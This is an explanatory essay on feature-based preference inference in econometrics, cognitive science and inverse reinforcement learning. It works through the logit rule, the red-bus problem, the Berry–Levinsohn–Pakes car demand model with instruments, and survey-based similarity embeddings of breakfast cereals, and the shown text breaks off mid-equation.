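# Inferring human preferences from choices: feature-based models in econometrics, cognitive science and inverse reinforcement learning

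## How preferences are inferred from choices

Preference inference uses people's choices to estimate what they want. Economists use sales records and travel surveys, for instance to forecast how a tax would change the demand for cars. Psychologists use the choices that volunteers make in experiments. Engineers use recordings of demonstrations, such as a person showing a robot how to carry a cup across a table, and call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It is the inverse of reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from behaviour instead of searching for behaviour that earns a given reward.

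All of these researchers rely on one formula, the logit rule. To use it, they must first describe the options in some way, and much of what goes wrong comes from that description.

### Goods as bundles of features

Economists usually trace the idea that people want the properties of goods, more than the goods themselves, to Kelvin Lancaster. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, first published in 1966, Lancaster (1976) assumed that every good has several characteristics in fixed proportions, and that consumers have preferences over these characteristics. Someone buying a train ticket, for example, may want to arrive by nine, have a seat, and not spend too much. Economists call such a property a characteristic or an attribute, and machine-learning researchers call it a feature.

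The practical attraction is that features carry over to options that do not exist yet. If a researcher knows how much travellers care about price and journey time, she can forecast demand for a train that nobody has run. To do that she writes the utility of option $j$, a number for how much the person wants it, as a weighted sum plus a remainder:

$$U_j = V_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad V_j = w_1 x_{j1} + w_2 x_{j2} + \dots + w_K x_{jK}$$

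Here $x_{jk}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in option $j$, and $w_k$ is the weight the person puts on that feature. The term $\varepsilon_j$ covers everything that affected the choice but was not measured. The weights are the preferences the researcher wants to infer. In machine learning, the weighted sum of the features is called the reward.

### Two routes to the logit rule

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the rule in 1959 by assuming that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. For example, if people choose tea over coffee two to one, that ratio stays the same when juice is added to the menu. This assumption is called the axiom of independence from irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

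The algebra from there is short. Pick any option $r$ as a yardstick and let $v(j)$ be the odds of choosing $j$ over $r$. Under the axiom those odds are the same in every menu, so $P(j) = v(j)\,P(r)$ whatever else is on offer. The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes $P(r)$, and the result is

$$P(j) = \frac{v(j)}{\sum_k v(k)}$$

Constant odds extend this to menus that leave $r$ out. Since $v$ is always positive, the researcher can write it as an exponential, $v(j) = e^{V_j}$. This gives the logit rule, in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. Luce's axiom does not determine how $v$ depends on price or journey time. Breitmoser, an economist at Bielefeld University, points out that researchers have to specify that link themselves, and that Daniel McFadden needed a separate axiom for it when he characterised the model for economists.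 The weighted sum is therefore an assumption added to Luce's axiom.

McFadden's own derivation assumed that people maximise utility. Economists often call the resulting model conditional logit, the name McFadden (1972) used in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. The idea of random utility is older, going back to Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that a person draws a utility scale at random on each occasion and then picks the option that ranks highest on it. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, observed that this is formally equivalent to a researcher drawing people at random from a population whose tastes differ but stay fixed. Each person can then be as rational as economic theory requires, and the randomness comes from which people the researcher samples.

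To get from there to a formula one needs a distribution for the unmeasured terms. Suppose they are independent of one another and each satisfies $\text{Prob}(\varepsilon < y) = \exp(-e^{-y})$. Statisticians now mostly call this lopsided bell curve the Gumbel or extreme value distribution (McFadden's survey has it as the Weibull). Option $j$ wins if its utility comes out at some level $u$ and every other option falls below $u$. Multiplying the density of the one event by the probabilities of the others, and adding up over all levels, gives

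$$P(j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(u - V_j)} \exp\Big(-\sum_k e^{-(u - V_k)}\Big)\, du = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

The substitution $t = e^{-u}$ evaluates the integral in one line. McFadden also proved the converse, that among independent, identically distributed noise terms, only the Gumbel distribution leads to Luce's formula. There is no deep psychological reason to believe that the noise is Gumbel. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) presents the Gumbel as the exceptional member of its family, the one for which the choice probabilities have a closed form.

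### A weight from two shares

Suppose two trains are alike except that one costs £2 less, and 73% of travellers take the cheaper one. With two options the logit rule reduces to

$$\ln \frac{P_A}{P_B} = V_A - V_B$$

The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so a £2 saving is worth 1 unit of utility and the weight on price is −0.5 per pound. If a second pair of trains have equal prices but one is ten minutes faster, and 62% of travellers take the faster one, the logarithm of 62/38 is 0.49, so each minute saved is worth about 0.05 units. Dividing 0.05 by 0.5 gives £0.10 per minute, which means these travellers would pay roughly £1 to save ten minutes. With many features and thousands of choices, the researcher applies the same logic but uses a computer to search for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

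What she has learned is less than it seems. Add 5 to the utility of both trains and every share stays where it was, so only differences in utility leave a trace in the data. The size of the noise causes more trouble. If the unmeasured terms are $\sigma$ times as large, the rule becomes

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{V_j/\sigma}}{\sum_k e^{V_k/\sigma}}$$

and doubling all the weights along with $\sigma$ changes nothing. Betancourt calls these two problems the translation redundancy and the scale redundancy. The −0.5 was never the weight on price. It was that weight divided by the noise.

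This matters when comparing two groups. Suppose a second group of travellers splits 62 to 38 over the £2 saving and 56 to 44 over the ten minutes. Both estimated weights are then about half those of the first group. The second group may care half as much about both money and time, or they may care just as much but choose twice as noisily, because they are in a hurry or because more of what influences their choices was not measured. More choices of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. The exchange rate of £1 for ten minutes is the same in both groups, however, which is one reason to report ratios of weights, often in money, instead of the raw weights.

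Preferences are identified if unlimited data of a given kind would single out one set of them. Here the ratios are identified but the absolute sizes are not. The numbers also don't automatically transfer from one setting to another. Betancourt warns that people may answer a survey about hypothetical purchases differently from how they spend.

### The same formula for paths

A robot that watches a person cross a room does not observe a pick from a menu. It observes a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions. If the person produced the trajectory to show what they want, researchers call it a demonstration. The usual model of such behaviour in robotics is the Boltzmann model, and Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace its descent from Luce. Treat each possible trajectory $\xi$ as an option, describe it by features $\phi(\xi)$ such as its length or its distance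 from an obstacle, and let the person choose it with probability density

$$p(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\phi(\xi))}}{\int e^{R_\theta(\phi(\bar\xi))}\, d\bar\xi}$$

This is the logit rule with reward $R$ in place of $V$, the weights $\theta$ in place of $w$, and an integral in place of the sum, because there are infinitely many ways to cross a room. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the econometric and the machine-learning work side by side and find that the two fields, with independent origins, converged on the same choice probabilities. (For choices made one after another, each affecting the next, both fields add a soft Bellman equation to account for the future.)

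A robot usually has to learn from a handful of demonstrations, so it makes sense to keep track of how uncertain the weights still are. Start with a belief $b(\theta)$ over the possible weights and update it by Bayes' rule after each trajectory:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\, p(\xi \mid \theta)}{\int b(\bar\theta)\, p(\xi \mid \bar\theta)\, d\bar\theta}$$

For example, suppose a robot watches someone who can reach a door by a 10-metre route across a lawn or a 12-metre route along the pavement. Under the first hypothesis, the person loses 1 unit of reward per metre on either route. Under the second, they also lose 4 units for walking on the grass. The probability that they take the pavement is $1/(1+e^{2})$, about 0.12, under the first hypothesis and 0.88 under the second. If the robot initially considers the hypotheses equally likely, seeing the person take the pavement once raises the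 probability it assigns to the second from 50% to 88%, and seeing them do so again raises it to 98%.

In practice, nobody can compute the integrals exactly for a real robot arm, so Bobu and colleagues approximated them with a finite list of candidate weights and a finite sample of trajectories.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu soon raised a counterexample to Luce's axiom, objecting in 1960 that the formula gives too much probability to options that people regard as near copies of one another. Most students meet a version of it that involves buses. *Nested logit models*, a set of lecture slides by Bierlaire, describes a commuter who can go by car or by bus, with equal travel times and no other measured feature. The utilities are equal, so the logit rule gives each option a share of 1/2. If some of the buses are then painted red, the others are left blue, and the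 two colors are entered as separate options, there are three options with equal utilities and each gets 1/3.

The predicted share of commuters who drive falls from 1/2 to 1/3 only because the buses now come in two colours. Unless people care about the colour of a bus, the sensible prediction is that the car keeps its 1/2 and the two buses get 1/4 each.

The same error can occur when an option is removed, and it is harder to spot. Suppose red and blue buses are both already running, and a researcher records shares of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. A logit model can match these shares exactly by giving the car a utility 0.69 higher than either bus. If the red buses then go out of service, the model keeps the odds of car to blue bus at two to one and predicts shares of 2/3 and 1/3. In fact, the red-bus riders would switch to the blue bus, leaving the car's share at 1/2. A perfect fit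 to one menu is therefore no evidence that the model has the right substitution pattern, meaning which options people turn to when their first choice becomes more expensive or disappears. Betancourt makes the general point that no amount of data from a single menu can reveal this pattern, so the researcher needs choices from several different menus.

IIA is not always wrong. Whether a second bus service draws people out of their cars depends on what it offers. Betancourt notes that one would expect it to draw some if it shortened the wait or freed up seats.

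McFadden's derivation assumes that the unmeasured terms are independent, and that assumption fails here. Whatever the researcher left out about the blue bus, such as the walk to the stop or the morning crowding, she also left out about the red one. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, the problem arises when only some of the options share unmeasured elements. If all of them do, the common part cancels when one compares utilities, and for the same reason a model with only two options can never violate IIA. If the two buses share exactly the same $\varepsilon$, a car that beats one bus also beats the other, so the car's share stays at one half.

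That diagnosis suggests letting the unmeasured terms be correlated across options. Hausman and Wise (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and offered a model that allows this correlation and that computers of the time could estimate. Another repair lets the weights differ from person to person, as in the mixed logit model. In McFadden's example, the options are a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. Some people like animals and some like machines, and anyone who clearly prefers the pony to one bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the other. Adding the second bicycle therefore hardly changes the pony's share.

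McFadden drew the broader conclusion from the bicycle example that any model will make this kind of mistake if it reduces each option to a single average utility and ignores how similar the options are. Changing the shape of the noise does not help if the model still ignores these similarities. A choice model's features therefore have to determine both how good each option is and how similar the options are to each other. Most of the later work on this problem follows from McFadden's conclusion.

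### Human-aligned features, and three ways to miss them

A model's representation is the full set of features it uses to describe the options, together with the distances between options that those features imply. People have representations too. For a commuter who never thinks about the colour of the bus, the red bus and the blue bus are at the same point, whereas a model that only names the options (car, red bus, blue bus) places all three equally far apart.

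Human-aligned features are features that a researcher chooses, or a computer learns, to match those people use. The term is not standard across economics, psychology and machine learning, but researchers in each field test such features in much the same way. They can ask people which options seem alike and compare the answers with the distances between options in the model, or they can change the set of options and check whether the model predicts what people then choose.

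A model is misspecified when its assumptions about the person differ from the process that produced the behaviour. Three kinds of misspecification are worth distinguishing, because correcting one may not help with the others.

*A feature is missing.* If the £2 saving in the train example always comes with a journey ten minutes longer, as cheap tickets often do, the traveller gains 1 unit from the price and loses 0.49 from the delay, so about 62% take the cheap train. A researcher with no data on journey times attributes their choices to price alone. She estimates a price weight of about −0.25 instead of the true −0.5, and concludes that these people care about half as much about money as they actually do. More data of this kind would make her more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

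*The distances between options are wrong*, as in the red bus example. A model can assign the right utility to every option on today's menu and still predict choices badly when an option is added or removed. The two faults overlap, since leaving out a shared feature such as "runs on a bus route" is one way to make the two buses seem too different. But a researcher can have data on every relevant feature and still use a model that gives differences nobody notices as much weight as differences everybody notices.

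*The person's own picture of the task differs from the modeller's.* A traveller takes the slow train every morning because she wrongly believes that the fast one does not stop at her station. A researcher whose model describes both trains completely and correctly infers that she dislikes speed. Better data about the trains will not help him, because his error concerns what she believes about them. Such gaps are common enough to worry about. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a review for engineers, Ho and Griffiths (2021) describe how expected utility theory let researchers derive decisions in any new setting from a person's utilities alone, but they say that its assumption of rationality is false. Psychologists have compiled a long list of shortcuts and biases since the 1970s, but it is hard for a modeller to know which will apply in a new situation.

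### Predicting a choice and saying what is good for the chooser

The researcher has misread the preferences of the woman on the slow train, but he still correctly predicts that she will take it tomorrow, which is enough for some purposes. Ho and Griffiths distinguish forward models, which predict what people will do given their beliefs and desires, from inverse models, which infer those beliefs and desires from actions. One can also forecast behaviour without any account of desires, by copying the patterns in past data, and this may work very well as long as conditions stay the same.

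Researchers go further because conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had some of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. Because the tax had varied so little, past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danish car owners want and used those estimates to simulate the market under other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could increase revenue, cut carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off.

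The results about revenue and emissions are predictions that events could refute. The claim that people are "better off" is different because it treats the utilities that best explain people's purchases as a measure of their good. That would be a mistake for the woman on the slow train, because a planner who trusted her inferred weights would conclude that slower trains suit her. Rawat and Rust also stress that many different reward functions can account for the same behaviour. Two of them may predict the same choices throughout the data but imply that different people gain from a reform.

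The noise term can be interpreted in two ways, even when the formula and data are the same. In the example of the two trains, 27% of travellers paid £2 more for what looked like an identical journey. Economists in the tradition Rawat and Rust describe assume that these travellers knew something the researcher did not, such as which train had the quiet carriage. If so, cancelling the more expensive train would hurt them. Roboticists who use the Boltzmann model usually describe people as noisily rational, which suggests that the 27% made a mistake and that cancelling the train would save each of them £2.

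## Car demand when quality is not measured

Some of the train travellers who paid £2 extra may have known about a quiet carriage that was missing from the researcher's data. The railway also knows about the carriage and can charge for it. Similarly, car makers know about qualities missing from the data on nearly every car they sell, and can charge for them. Higher prices therefore tend to come with better unmeasured quality, so a simple logit model badly understates how much car buyers care about price.

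Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, showed how to correct for this without knowing who bought which car. They had list prices and sales for essentially every model sold in the United States from 1971 to 1990, or 2,217 observations, counting each model once per year. Besides price, they described each car by four features: horsepower relative to weight, size, miles per dollar of petrol, and whether air conditioning was standard. They admit that the list is ad hoc, and they included air conditioning mainly as a proxy for luxury.

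### A term for what the data leave out

They started from a logit model in which household $i$ gets this utility from car $j$:

$$U_{ij} = x_j\beta - \alpha p_j + \xi_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_j$ holds the measured features, $\beta$ their weights, $p_j$ the price in thousands of 1983 dollars, and $-\alpha$ the weight on price. The new term, $\xi_j$, is the car's unobserved quality, which covers style, prestige, reputation and anything else that buyers value on average but the data omit. It is the same for every household, whereas the Gumbel term $\varepsilon_{ij}$ varies across households.

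Much of the earlier work left $\xi_j$ out. The sample is in effect the whole country, about 100 million households, so idiosyncratic tastes average out, and a model without $\xi_j$ should reproduce the market shares almost exactly if it is correct. These models don't, and statistical tests almost always reject them.

To expose $\xi_j$, Berry and colleagues turned the logit rule around. Let option 0 be buying no new car, with its measured utility set to zero. The ratio of car $j$'s share $s_j$ to the share $s_0$ of households that buy none is then the exponential of the car's average utility, and taking logarithms gives

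$$\ln s_j - \ln s_0 = x_j\beta - \alpha p_j + \xi_j$$

The left side uses only observed shares. If 0.1% of households buy a certain car and 90% buy none, it equals −6.8. If the car's features and price predict −7.3, its unobserved quality is +0.5. The weights can now be estimated by an ordinary linear regression, with $\xi_j$ as the residual.

That regression puts the price weight at −0.089. In a logit model, a 1% price rise reduces the sales of a car with a small market share by about $\alpha p_j$ percent, so at this weight any car cheaper than about $11,200 loses less than 1% of its sales. The estimate therefore implies that demand was inelastic for 1,494 of the 2,217 models. This is inconsistent with firms maximizing profit, since a firm facing inelastic demand could raise its price, build fewer cars and take in more money. The estimate was also precise, with a standard error of only 0.004.

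Good cars have higher prices. Firms know roughly what $\xi_j$ is for their own cars, and they charge more where it is high because buyers will pay. Better cars may also cost more to build, although this seems to matter less. In the fuller model described below, the correlation between unobserved quality and the unexplained part of production cost was only 0.17. Expensive cars therefore sell better than their measured features would suggest, and a researcher who runs the ordinary regression mistakes this for indifference to price.

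### The bias in two parts

The same thing can happen in any choice model with a missing feature. Suppose a person compares two options that differ by $p$ in price and by $q$ in quality, and the true utility difference is $\beta p + \gamma q$ plus logit noise $e$. Quality tends to follow price, so write $q = \lambda p + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the part of quality that has nothing to do with price. Substituting for $q$, the utility difference becomes

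$$(\beta + \gamma\lambda)\,p + (\gamma\eta + e)$$

A researcher with no data on quality loses twice. Her price weight shifts from $\beta$ to $\beta + \gamma\lambda$, because price now stands in for the quality that comes with it. The leftover quality $\gamma\eta$ goes into the noise, and since a logit model can only estimate weights relative to the size of the noise, all of them shrink. For a rough formula, treat the logit noise as a normal variable with variance 2.9, which is the closest match. If $\eta$ is normal with variance $\tau^2$, the estimate is

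$$\hat\beta \approx (\beta + \gamma\lambda)\sqrt{\frac{2.9}{2.9 + \gamma^2\tau^2}}$$

Suppose the true weights are −1 on the price difference and +1 on the quality difference, and the quality difference is 0.8 times the price difference plus independent normal noise of variance 2. The shift changes the price weight from −1 to −0.2. The shrinkage then multiplies it by approximately $\sqrt{2.9/4.9}$, or 0.77, so the researcher estimates about −0.15 and underestimates how much these people care about price by a factor of almost seven. (When price differences are small, the exact factor is nearer 0.73, which still gives −0.15.)

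The shrinkage tends to surprise people who know linear regression, where leaving out a variable that is uncorrelated with the others does not bias their weights. Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, derived it for choices between two options, using the probit model, which has normal rather than Gumbel noise. The shrinkage is less serious than the shift, which changes the ratios between weights. Shrinkage reduces all the weights by the same factor, so it does not change their ratios or any estimate of what people would pay for a faster train.

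The shift distorts forecasts in the same lopsided way. Suppose the two options start at the same price, and the seller of one then raises its price by 1 without improving it. In the example, that option's share falls from 50% to about 32%, but the researcher's weight of −0.15 gives a forecast of 46%. If she had instead observed prices set by coin toss, so that quality no longer followed price, she would have estimated a weight of about −0.77 and forecast the 32% correctly. The extra noise is part of people's choices, so a forecast of shares should include it.

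Only the shift affects the car regression. After converting the shares into utilities, the researcher fits a linear model, so the part of $\xi_j$ that is unrelated to price and the features stays in the residual and does not bias the coefficients.

### Instruments

Nobody sets car prices by coin toss. The usual substitute is an instrument, a variable that moves the price of a car but has no connection with its unobserved quality. Write $\delta_j$ for the average utility $\ln s_j - \ln s_0$, and leave the measured features aside for a moment. If an instrument $z$ is uncorrelated with $\xi$, then

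$$-\alpha = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(z, \delta)}{\operatorname{cov}(z, p)}$$

In other words, the researcher uses only the price differences that $z$ accounts for, and asks how much utility changes along with them.

Berry and colleagues took their instruments from the other cars on the market. A car with many close rivals has to sell for little more than it costs to make, whereas an equally good car with no close rivals can carry a large markup. The two differ in price for a reason that has nothing to do with how good they are. So for each feature, size for instance, they added up the sizes of the firm's other cars and, separately, the sizes of all its competitors' cars, and used both sums as instruments. The results changed a great deal:

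| Berry and colleagues, logit | Ordinary regression | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on price (per $1,000) | −0.089 | −0.216 |
| Weight on horsepower/weight | −0.121 | 1.965 |
| Weight on air conditioning | −0.035 | 1.289 |
| Weight on miles per dollar | 0.263 | 0.052 |
| Weight on size | 2.341 | 2.355 |
| Models with inelastic demand (of 2,217) | 1,494 | 22 |

The price weight more than doubles, and inelastic demand all but disappears. (The paper prints a standard error of 0.123 for the new price weight. That is probably a misprint, since a range of two such errors either way would include zero, yet the authors report that the same range gives only 7 to 101 inelastic models.)

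Leaving out quality also distorted the inferred taste for features that the researchers had measured well, as the other rows show. In the ordinary regression, buyers appear, if anything, to dislike power and air conditioning. Powerful, air-conditioned cars are expensive, and because the price weight is too close to zero, the regression can fit their modest sales only with low weights on those features.

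All this depends on the assumption that a car's average unobserved quality does not vary with the measured features of any car on the market, including its own. This is easy to doubt, because the same people at the same firm decide on the engine and the upholstery, and rival firms crowd into the parts of the market where cars sell well. Berry and colleagues acknowledged that if some process determines measured and unmeasured features together, their assumption holds only if that process has "very specific properties". They considered a weaker assumption, about how the quality of a given model changes from year to year, but set it aside because it would have demanded much more of the data.

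Their own forecasts show that features do respond to demand. They had used the model to predict the average fuel economy of new cars after the petrol price rise of 1973, holding the features of the cars on sale fixed. The predictions were almost exact for 1974 and 1975 but got worse from 1976, by which time manufacturers had begun to bring out small, efficient models.

*Estimating Demand with Recentered Instruments* (2025) contains a simulation of how much damage this can do. Each region in it has a favourite value of one feature, and firms launch more products near that value. Popular products then sit in crowded parts of the market, so crowding is no longer independent of how much people want the product. Instruments built from the distances between products gave biased estimates, including for the price weight, while the paper's own alternative remained unbiased. A simulation can't tell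 us how large the bias is for real cars. But the move from −0.089 to −0.216 is in the direction that the story about hidden quality predicts, and I would be surprised if

 the true weight were as close to zero as the ordinary regression puts it.

### Weights that differ from buyer to buyer

Instruments do not fix the logit rule's other weakness, which the red bus example showed. In the car data, the instrumented logit model implies that every car is priced about the same amount above cost, from $4,630 for a BMW to $4,805 for a Chevrolet Cavalier. It also implies that if the price of a BMW rises, a Mercedes and a Yugo (a very cheap small car) with equal market shares gain the same number of its buyers.

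Mixed logit, also called the random coefficients model, lets the weights vary across households. Household $i$ puts the weight $\beta_k + \sigma_k\nu_{ik}$ on feature $k$, where $\nu_{ik}$ is a random draw with mean zero and variance one. The researcher estimates the average weight $\beta_k$ and the spread $\sigma_k$.

A small example shows why it helps to let tastes vary between buyers. Suppose two large cars and one small car are on sale, all equally good otherwise. Half the buyers put a weight of +3 on a car being large, and the other half put −3 on it. Applying the logit rule to each half gives each large car about 27% of the market and the small car 47%. If one large car is withdrawn, 88% of its buyers move to the other large car, because nearly all of them like large cars. An ordinary logit model that fits the original shares equally well predicts that only 36% would do so.

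With varying weights the shares no longer have a simple formula. Berry and colleagues approximated them by simulating many households, and recovered each car's average utility by trial and correction:

$$\delta_j^{\text{new}} = \delta_j + \ln s_j^{\text{observed}} - \ln s_j^{\text{predicted}}(\delta)$$

This step raises a car's utility if the model predicts too small a share for it, and lowers the utility if the predicted share is too large. They proved that only one set of utilities matches the observed shares, and that a version of this procedure with an upper limit on the utilities converges to it. Subtracting the contribution of features and price then leaves $\xi_j$, as before. They also let price sensitivity depend on income, for which they had national survey data.

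The results are much closer to how a car market behaves. A $1,000 price rise on the Mazda 323 increases the Nissan Sentra's share by about 0.7% and has no visible effect on the BMW 735i's. Estimated markups run from $801 on the Mazda to $10,975 on the BMW, and demand is elastic for all 2,217 models. The average weight on miles per dollar is indistinguishable from zero, but this average hides a large spread, since buyers of small cars care a lot about fuel costs and buyers of luxury cars hardly at all.

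The average taste for power and the spread of tastes around it are hard to tell apart, since a high value of either can explain why powerful cars are popular. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes found them much harder to separate with one year of data than with twenty, which fits Betancourt's point that a single menu cannot reveal substitution. Their later paper, *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data* (2004), used buyers' second choices, which is close to observing what each buyer does when the first choice is unavailable.

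Random weights can make two cars similar only through features in the model, so they can't capture similarity that comes from a feature the researcher never recorded. Huch and Keane (2026), in *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks*, note that independence from irrelevant alternatives still holds for each individual in a mixed logit model once that person's weights are fixed. They tested this restriction on household purchases of laundry detergent by allowing the leftover noise to be correlated across products. They strongly rejected independent noise, and the predicted substitution between products changed materially.

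The estimated markups also depend heavily on the choice of features. When Berry and colleagues entered horsepower and weight separately, instead of as a ratio, the estimated markup on a Lexus LS400 fell from $9,030 to $4,791. When they added a reliability rating and the maker's home region, the markup on a Nissan Maxima rose from $2,881 to $6,941. The general pattern of higher markups on more expensive cars mostly held up, but these shifts give reason to doubt the estimate for any particular car.

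### Can a flexible function replace a missing feature?

The models so far assume, for convenience, that utility is a weighted sum of features. A neural network can learn nonlinear effects and interactions that the modeller did not specify. Bagheri, Ghasri and Barlow (2025), in *RUM-NN*, built one that still assumes people choose the option with the highest utility. With linear utility and independent Gumbel noise, it matched the performance of ordinary logit. When those restrictions were relaxed, it did better on travel data from Switzerland and London.

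Singh, Liu and Yoganarasimhan (2023), in *Choice Models and Permutation Invariance*, dropped the utility function altogether. Their network maps the features of a product and its rivals directly to a market share. Earlier methods this flexible needed impractical amounts of data as the number of products grew. One was limited to two products, and another needed over 100,000 markets for fifty. Singh and colleagues made the problem manageable by designing the network so that the order in which a car's rivals are listed doesn't affect its predicted share. On the 1971–1990 car data, they obtained price elasticities in line with the existing literature.

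They did so, however, only after correcting for the link between price and unobserved demand, and their correction needs instruments as well. It is not hard to see why. Given enough data, a flexible function $f$ of the measured features and price will settle on

$$f(x, p) = x\beta - \alpha p + E[\xi \mid x, p]$$

where the last term is the average unobserved quality of cars with those features and that price. Because dearer cars tend to be better, this term rises with price and hides part of buyers' dislike of paying. A more flexible function traces the sum more accurately but can't split it. The exception is a missing quality that the measured features fully determine, for example if buyers value some particular combination of size and power. Then the last term depends on $x$ alone, and a flexible function can absorb it without touching the price weight.

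Chib, Shin and Simoni (2026), in *Testing for Endogeneity*, come close to testing this directly on the same 2,217 observations by replacing the straight-line effects of the continuous features with flexible curves. In models that assume price is unrelated to unobserved quality, the price weight hardly changed, from −0.089 to −0.087. In models that drop this assumption and rely on the instruments, the weight was −0.183 with straight lines and −0.143 with curves. Their statistical comparison favoured dropping the assumption in both cases. The test is not conclusive, because their curves don't include every interaction a neural network could learn, but it gives little sign that the ordinary regression's problem was a lack of flexibility.

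Flexibility mattered once the models allowed price to vary with unobserved quality. Chib and colleagues conclude that part of the high price sensitivity in the original linear model came from leaving out the curves. A price weight of −0.143 would make demand inelastic for every car under about $7,000, more than a quarter of the models, so the count of 22 looks less reliable than it did in 1995. The full model with varying weights does not depend on that number.

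Testing the model's predictions won't necessarily reveal the problem either. In the worked example, a weight of −0.15 predicts choices well as long as quality follows price, but fails when someone changes the price alone. Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same point about travel in *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling*. If an unmeasured common cause produced the association between a variable and people's choices, the association can be strong and yet changing the variable can have little effect. Their network predicts about as well as ordinary logit, but it also estimates how travellers' attributes depend on one another, so that a simulated rise in income changes how many people own cars.

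The remaining option is to measure more of what buyers see. *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals* (2026) includes product attributes such as visual design and user friendliness, which ordinary numeric data capture poorly. Its model still uses instruments when prices respond to demand.

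## Breakfast cereals described by survey judgements of similarity

Numeric data miss some of what buyers see, but researchers can learn about it by asking buyers which products seem alike. The 2020 Toyota Camry and the 2020 Mini Clubman, for example, have almost the same horsepower, fuel economy, passenger room and weight. In *Triplet Embeddings for Demand Estimation*, Magnolfi, McClure and Sorensen (2022) suspect that few buyers would consider the two cars similar, and they propose using people's judgements of similarity instead of such measurements. They tried this on breakfast cereals because good nutritional data exist to compare with the judgements.

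Each page of the online survey named a reference cereal, such as Froot Loops, and showed eight others. The respondent ticked the two most similar to the reference. Each ticked cereal is judged closer to the reference than each of the six unticked ones, so a page yields 2 × 6 = 12 statements of the form "A is closer to B than to C", which researchers call triplets. Wilber, Kwak and Belongie had used the same kind of grid with photographs of food in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons* (2014), asking which two dishes would taste most like a third. Asking for four ticks out of eight would yield 16 triplets a page but make the task harder.

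The respondents were University of Wisconsin undergraduates and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The Turk workers earned $1.10 for 20 pages, which took about five minutes. They supplied 54,348 triplets in less than a day for roughly $300. The final sample has more than 175,000 triplets.

### From triplets to a map

To turn the triplets into features, the economists used an algorithm from van der Maaten and Weinberger (2012), in *Stochastic Triplet Embedding*. It gives every cereal a position $x_i$ in a space with a chosen number of dimensions. Such a list of coordinates, learned from data so that similar items lie close together, is an embedding. The closeness of two cereals is

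$$s_{ij} = \left(1 + \frac{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2}{\alpha}\right)^{-\frac{\alpha+1}{2}}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how quickly closeness falls with distance. If a respondent said that $i$ is closer to $j$ than to $k$, the model gives that answer the probability

$$\pi_{ijk} = \frac{s_{ij}}{s_{ij} + s_{ik}}$$

This is Luce's formula for a choice between two options, with closeness in place of $v$. The algorithm searches for the positions that maximise the sum of $\ln \pi_{ijk}$ over all triplets.

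Suppose one triplet is that Froot Loops are closer to Fruity Cheerios than to Cocoa Puffs, and the map currently has Fruity Cheerios at distance 2 from Froot Loops and Cocoa Puffs at distance 1. With $\alpha = 1$, closeness is $1/(1 + \text{distance}^2)$, so the closeness values are 0.2 and 0.5. This gives $\pi = 0.2/0.7 = 0.29$, whose logarithm is −1.25. Swapping the two distances raises $\pi$ to 0.71 and the logarithm to −0.34. With no other data, the algorithm would move Fruity Cheerios to the same point as Froot Loops and keep moving Cocoa Puffs further away, with $\pi$ approaching 1. That doesn't happen here because Cocoa Puffs also appear in thousands of other triplets, many of which have a higher $\pi$ when Cocoa Puffs are near other cereals.

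Van der Maaten and Weinberger argued that a map can satisfy the triplets and still misrepresent the items. In the example, distances of 1 and 1.01 would satisfy the triplet, but $\pi$ would be barely above one half, so the algorithm would keep moving the cereals apart. Careless answers have a limited effect on the map, because closeness falls slowly at long range. A badly violated triplet, with the ticked cereal at distance 10 and the unticked one at distance 1, lowers the sum by about 4. If closeness followed a bell curve, $e^{-\text{distance}^2}$, it would lower the sum by 99.

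The computer has to choose 516 numbers, six for each of the 86 cereals. It starts from initial positions and repeatedly shifts them in whatever direction raises the sum, converging within minutes. Magnolfi and colleagues stopped at six dimensions because a seventh hardly changed the distances between cereals (the correlation was 0.99). They also rebuilt the map from 100 random resamples of the triplets. The ranking of distances in even the most unusual of these maps was almost identical to the average, so sampling error in the survey is a minor concern.

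The resulting map groups sugary fruit cereals in one region and sugary chocolate ones in another. It also places Cocoa Pebbles closer to Cocoa Krispies than to Tootie Frooties, which are fruit-flavoured, as people who have eaten all three would expect. Measured by sugar, fibre and calories from fat, Cocoa Pebbles are instead closer to Tootie Frooties.

### Distances that govern substitution

The map contains no information about what people want, so the economists took that from 2017 supermarket sales data with 684,476 weekly observations. They used the map in two different models.

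The simpler one is a regression of each cereal's sales on all the prices:

$$\ln q_{jt} = a_j + b_j \ln p_{jt} + \sum_{k \neq j} f(d_{jk}) \ln p_{kt} + e_{jt}$$

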